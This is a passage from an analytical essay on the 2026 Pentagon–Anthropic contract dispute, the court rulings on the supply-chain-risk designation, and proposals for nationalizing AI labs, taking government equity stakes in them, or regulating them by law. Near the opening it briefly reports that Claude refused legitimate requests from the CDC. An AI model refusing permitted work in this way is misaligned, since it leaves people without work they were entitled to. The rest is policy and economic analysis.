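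The best-documented refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. These refusals show that training can block a legitimate request, but they are weak evidence about Claude Gov because the CDC is a civilian agency and was using the ordinary commercial model.

The majority also had to decide what "manipulate" means, because section 4713 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. It read the word as meaning only to arrange or control skillfully, with no bad motive required. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", according to extracts in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). An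 openly stated contract term does not fit that description. Henderson objected that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable would certainly count as a manipulator. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, shares her concern.

Both courts inferred a motive from the sequence of events, but they reached opposite conclusions. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the department acted only when the company refused the clause. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," he wrote, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin noted that the limits had also been in place for years without causing trouble, and that talk of supply chain risk began only after the dispute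 became public. Michael's memorandum supports her inference, since it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. Both the refusal and the publicity probably mattered.

Together, the rulings let the department keep Claude out of its own supply chain but reject the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would likely grant it, since the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

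### Who was holding up whom?

The case against the government is that it agreed to two limits, let Anthropic invest on that basis, then demanded that the company remove them and punished it for refusing. The economist Luigi Zingales has looked at the dispute in terms of buyer power and its effect on investment. If a dominant buyer can rewrite terms after a supplier has paid for clearances and special models, the next supplier will want more money up front or will build less.

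The department saw itself as the party at risk. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations and said that American troops would never be "held hostage" by technology companies. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the argument more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. Thayer argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses, and that Lin's ruling underrates this uncertainty.

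This argument has force because contracts are incomplete. Neither "mass surveillance" nor "autonomous warfare" is precisely defined, so someone has to decide the doubtful cases. A usage policy gives the supplier a say in those cases, whereas an "any lawful use" clause leaves them to the department, subject to law that it often interprets in secret. The two sides were therefore bargaining over residual control rights, even if neither had a particular forbidden operation in mind.

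Two incidents made the department's fear more concrete. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. An army that needs an answer during an operation is in much the same position as the newspaper that cannot delay printing. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. But he identified no attempt to stop it, and Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

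The department had shown only a risk of future hold-up. Anthropic was defending limits that were already in the contract, and there is no sign that it used the military's dependence to ask for a higher price or wider control. The usual protection against this risk is a second supplier, which the department was already arranging.

GenAI.mil also complicates the case against the government. Claude was not yet on the platform, so the department could set new conditions for it and Anthropic could decline them. If the department had only kept Claude off GenAI.mil, that would have been ordinary bargaining. Even ending the existing work when the contracts allowed it would have been a normal risk of selling to the government. Lin accepted that the department may choose its own vendors.

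The January memorandum and the February ultimatum went further because they put existing work at risk. Hold-up is a fair description here, because Anthropic's clearance and its government models would lose much of their value if the company refused. That gave the department leverage it would not have had in 2023.

Most of the pressure, though, came from the threat to Anthropic's other business. Anthropic estimated in court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The July agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, so even a $2 billion loss would be at least 20 times as large. A threat to make defense contractors drop a company would put pressure on any lab with large corporate customers, including one that had never applied for a clearance. This was mainly coercion rather than hold-up, because the threat would have worked even before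 Anthropic made its investment.

The outcome also fits Grossman and Hart's model poorly, because renegotiation did not lead the two sides to make the best use of what they had built. The talks collapsed, Anthropic lost the business, and the department lost an AI model its own secretary had praised. Anthropic maintained that dropping the limits would erode its founding purpose, and a company that holds to such a position may refuse even when refusing costs more money than giving in.

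Labs also have not visibly retreated from government work, although the underinvestment argument would predict that they would. OpenAI signed at once, and Anthropic itself later put substantial resources into Mythos security work at no charge to national security customers. But it may be too early to tell, and Anthropic had an obvious reason to repair relations with the government.

Future suppliers at least know about the "any lawful use" clause before they spend anything, which reduces the danger of hold-up. The D.C. Circuit's definition of "manipulate" increases that danger, because a lab might negotiate an exception with one secretary, build its product around that exception, and find that a later secretary regards it as a security risk. If the September ruling stands, the department will find it harder to credibly promise to respect such limits.

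## Nationalization and other answers to the fear of expropriation

The Pentagon tried to change what Anthropic would sell and who it could sell to, but did not try to own the company. Nationalization, meaning state ownership and control of AI development, would end the bargaining by merging the two sides. Some people predict it, some want it, and others have proposed several ways to make it unnecessary or to reassure investors that it won't happen.

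### "The Project"

The best-known forecast is *The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He expected people in Washington to grow more worried around 2026 or 2027, after frightening demonstrations such as AI hacking critical systems. He predicted that a few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, would arrive by 2030.

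Aschenbrenner thought outright nationalization was possible, but that the labs' relationship with the government would more likely resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's with the Pentagon. Labs, cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture through defense contracts, and the labs would "voluntarily" merge into it (the quotation marks are his). Companies could develop civilian uses later, just as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

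His reasons were nearly all about security. He thought China could easily steal a startup's models and that no private company could prevent this alone. He compared letting a chief executive control superintelligence to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. He also expected regulation to be too slow for a crisis where the facts changed every week.

Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't involve hold-up. He doesn't claim that labs would overcharge the government or that officials would reopen their deals, and he doesn't discuss what shareholders would receive. His point about command comes closest to hold-up, because it concerns who makes the decisions that contracts leave open. But any merger would need a price, and the government could lower it by threatening restrictions. If a lab is worth 100 on its own and the restrictions would cut that to 40, its owners should accept any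 offer above 40, even if the deal is called "voluntary".

So far, Aschenbrenner has been more accurate about the government's alarm than about how it would respond. Mythos's hacking abilities frightened officials, and the government started controlling releases. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that a congressional commission had already recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". But Congress has passed no law creating one, the labs are still competitors, and the Pentagon removed a leading lab from its supply chain. His forecast runs to 2028, so it could still come true.

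*An AI Manhattan project is not inevitable* disputes the premise. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet the government is only a customer for them, and often not the largest. Nationalizing these industries would have been costly, and it wasn't needed to keep secrets or stay ahead. Aschenbrenner could reply that a thief can copy a whole model in one go, unlike a steel industry. But private contractors already build stealth aircraft in secret, so secrecy does not by itself require state ownership.

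### Owning the lab but not its staff

A takeover would give the state residual control rights over a lab's models and data centers, but not over its researchers, and much of a lab's value depends on what they build next. Suppose a lab is worth 100, 40 for its current model and 60 for its staff's future work. If half the staff leave after a takeover, taking half the future work with them, the state gets 70. Those who stay can see that the state would lose more if they left too, so the state would have to bargain with them instead of with shareholders, and they could ask for more money or for a say in how the government uses the model.

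Aschenbrenner expected researchers to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". He meant these measures as protection against spies, but they would also weaken researchers' bargaining position. Researchers could respond by putting in less effort, as Grossman and Hart predict for the managers of an acquired firm, or by never joining.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a state should run a service itself and when it should hire a private firm. Whoever runs the service can look for ways to cut costs or improve quality, and no contract can specify every aspect of quality. A private contractor can cut costs without asking and keep the savings, even if quality suffers. To get paid for an improvement, it has to negotiate with the government, so it keeps only part of the gain. A public manager has less reason to pursue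 either kind of change, because both need approval and the manager is easier to replace. Contracting therefore produces more innovation but more harmful cost-cutting. In prisons, for example, a private operator might save money on guards, leading to more violence.

For a frontier lab, the harmful saving might be a skipped safety test. Suppose skipping the test saves 10 but does 30 of harm that the contract doesn't cover, and an innovation would cost 15 to develop and be worth 40 to the government. A contractor that keeps half of the 40 develops the innovation, while a public manager who expects only a quarter does not. Contracting then loses 20 on the test and gains 25 on the innovation, for a net gain of 5. State ownership brings neither the loss nor the gain, so it becomes the better choice once the harm from skipping the test exceeds 35.

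Disagreements about nationalizing AI are often about the size of that harm, and may also be about whether officials would run the test. A government racing China might skip it too, and Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent.

### The cost of a possible seizure

The mere chance of a takeover can discourage investment. Suppose a lab can invest 60 in a project that returns 100 if the lab keeps it. If the state will seize the project without compensation with probability *q*, the lab's expected return is 100 × (1 − *q*), which falls below the 60 invested once *q* exceeds 40 percent.

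If the state would repay the cost of 60 after a seizure, the investment stays worthwhile but is less profitable. The lab's expected profit is 40 × (1 − *q*), which is 24 instead of 40 at a 40 percent chance of seizure. A lab that could safely earn a profit of 30 elsewhere would do so once the chance of seizure passed 25 percent.

Repaying the cost of a seized model also leaves the lab to bear the cost of its failures, because a state would seize only the successes. Suppose a lab spends 60 on each of two models. One fails and the other returns 150, for a total profit of 30. If the state takes the successful model and repays the 60 it cost, the lab loses 60 overall. Even with repayment, the lab should expect to lose money if the chance of seizure exceeds one in three.

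Under the takings clause of the Fifth Amendment, the US government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually interpret this as market value, not just the owner's costs. The clause does not give owners a right to keep the property. A lab would be hard to value because most of its value depends on future models. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a tugboat requisitioned in wartime, the Supreme Court held that the government need not pay for a price increase that its own demand had caused. The same rule could reduce the compensation for a lab that is valuable partly because the government badly needs its models.

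The Takings Clause protects owners much less against regulation than against seizure. Since *Penn Central* (1978), courts have usually weighed the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action, and owners seldom win. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had submitted trade secrets to get its pesticides approved. The Court held that disclosing them could be a taking if the company had submitted them while the law guaranteed confidentiality, but not if it had submitted them after Congress changed the terms. A lab that gives the government early access to its models would likewise have a stronger claim if it first obtained a legal guarantee of confidentiality.

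The 1952 steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, protects companies against a president who acts alone. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that power. But Congress could authorize a seizure of AI labs, and *Youngstown* would then give them little protection.

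*Youngstown* does not stop a president from using powers that Congress has already granted. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a president might use the Defense Production Act to make labs accept government contracts and to control the supply of computing power. That could amount to a ban on frontier training outside a government project, which would leave shareholders owning companies that could no longer do their main business. No court has approved such a use of the Act.

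### Control without ownership

In *Soft Nationalization*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng and Katzke (2024) thought a single government AI project was unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons. They expected the government to add partial controls as its security concerns grew, until regulation became hard to distinguish from nationalization. They saw full nationalization as a last resort.

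Their forecast fits 2026 better than Aschenbrenner's. The government imposed that summer's release controls without owning a lab, and it could still relax each one.

Partial controls can add up to expropriation. Suppose a lab has spent 60 on an investment that would return 100, and the government then introduces three controls that each cost the lab 15. The return falls to 55, which is less than the lab spent, but the lab keeps operating because 55 is better than nothing. It would struggle to win compensation, since courts have rejected takings claims over losses much larger than 45 percent. For investors, soft nationalization could therefore be worse than a formal seizure, which would at least oblige the government to pay.

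Soft nationalization doesn't make anyone's promises more credible. The government can still add controls, and only their usefulness and whatever limits Congress and the courts impose protect the labs.

### The state as a shareholder

Company leaders discussed nationalization openly in early 2026, during the Pentagon dispute. Altman said it might be better for a government project to build AGI, but that this seemed unlikely on the current path. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, a company that sells software to the military, warned other technology companies that they were inviting nationalization if they eliminated white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. This was more a warning than a policy recommendation. By October, nationalization also had open support on the left. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs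 should not control.

Most official proposals have involved the government acquiring shares in AI labs. On June 5, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", while Anthropic was not taking part, according to *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026). Altman later suggested that all the leading labs give 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

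Senator Bernie Sanders went much further. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). An independent commission would manage the fund and could block company decisions that harmed the public. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) puts the fund's estimated value at $7 trillion, so a 5 percent annual dividend would pay each American about $1,000. Congress has not passed the bill.

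In the example above, a 50 percent share tax would leave the lab with 50 from an investment that cost 60. If the lab expected the tax, it would not invest. If the tax came as a surprise and investors believed it would never happen again, investment might continue as before. But the government has a commitment problem, since after collecting half the shares once, it may be tempted to do it again. Courts rarely treat taxes as takings, so the owners might also get no compensation, though they could challenge the tax on other constitutional grounds.

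Shares could, however, make the government more careful with the labs. Suppose officials are considering a demand that is worth 10 to the government and would cost a lab 40. With a 5 percent stake, the government would lose only 2 as a shareholder, so it would still make the demand. It would hold back only if its stake were above 25 percent. Altman's 5 percent would therefore bring the labs more goodwill than protection. A stake large enough to restrain the government would be a large expropriation unless the government paid for it. The same incentive could make officials reluctant to block a dangerous but profitable model.

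### Spreading the shares across the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, wants to spread ownership so widely that seizing a lab would hurt too many powerful people. He proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people, funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. No country could hold more than perhaps 20 percent. Some shares could carry many more votes than others, so foreigners might share the profits without gaining control. The US government, as the likely host, could still regulate the companies and block unsafe models. It would promise not to nationalize them, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

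Several deterrents would back up the promise. Politically influential shareholders would oppose a seizure because they would lose money. Mining and infrastructure companies similarly bring in prominent local families as co-investors, and Kennecott's allies helped it win compensation in Chile. The company could also keep some data centers and model weights abroad. In the most elaborate version, foreign governments would hold cryptographic keys, and American data centers would stop working unless enough of those governments kept sending signed messages.

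Suppose that seizing the company would be worth 100 to the government, and that keeping 30 percent of the assets abroad reduces this to 70. If the government would lose 50 from shareholders' anger and 25 from breaking a treaty, its losses would outweigh its gain. Now suppose the company becomes ten times as valuable. The government could capture 700, and the treaty penalty is still 25. The shareholders have ten times as much to lose, so the loss from their opposition might rise to 500. Wide shareholding deters seizure better than a fixed penalty as the company grows more valuable, but on these numbers the total loss of 525 would no longer be enough to outweigh the gain.

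Bostrom sees this danger himself. Defense contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in politically important districts. An AGI company might earn enormous profits, employ relatively few people and face a public that blames it for lost jobs, which would make it a more tempting target than they are.

Critics can also object that poor people own few shares. Bostrom replies that nationalization would spread ownership even less equally across the world. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he estimates that worldwide stock ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. An AGI project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96.

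Aschenbrenner's concerns about security are harder to answer. Storing model weights in several countries gives spies more places to steal them from, and a Pentagon that wouldn't accept two contractual limits on Claude is unlikely to accept foreign governments holding a shutdown switch. Investors who would resist a seizure might also resist an expensive safety rule, so the same protection could weaken legitimate regulation. The threat of retaliation may also fail when it matters most, because a government that expects AGI to give it a decisive lead has little reason to care whether foreigners will invest again.

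### Asking for binding rules

Leading labs have also asked the government to restrict them. On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" (webindia123, 2026, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*). It has no legal force, so a company that broke it would mainly risk its reputation and the administration's goodwill.

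Dario Amodei wants Congress to go further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, outlines a law built on five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the details:

- Labs would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine the models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.
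- Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with access close to an employee's.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps by making labs wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The law would moderate the pace of progress across the whole industry.

Amodei does not present his proposal as protection against expropriation, and the power to block internal training would increase the state's leverage over labs. But the government could also object before a lab had paid for training, which would reduce the danger of hold-up. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Labs could ask a court to enforce that process, which they could not easily do with the unpublished directive of June 2026.

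The law would also make the labs' promises more credible. Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November to January and now waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on improving later ones, but it could reverse either decision at any time. Amodei argues that one company could endanger the public by defecting even if the others behaved well, so only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

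David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, but the many businesses building small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and modify them. Sacks's objection is weaker if the law covers only frontier models, as Amodei's outline does, but it would still apply to a startup trying to reach the frontier.

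Some critics on the left also distrust the labs' motives but want stronger regulation. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out that bank regulators have an effect because the government backs them with serious penalties. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei's November plan partly answers the point about penalties, since a government that can stop a release can impose a very large cost on a lab.

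Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. A law that did pass would be hard to repeal for similar reasons, so labs could rely on it more than on an executive order, but it could not stop a later Congress from changing the terms.
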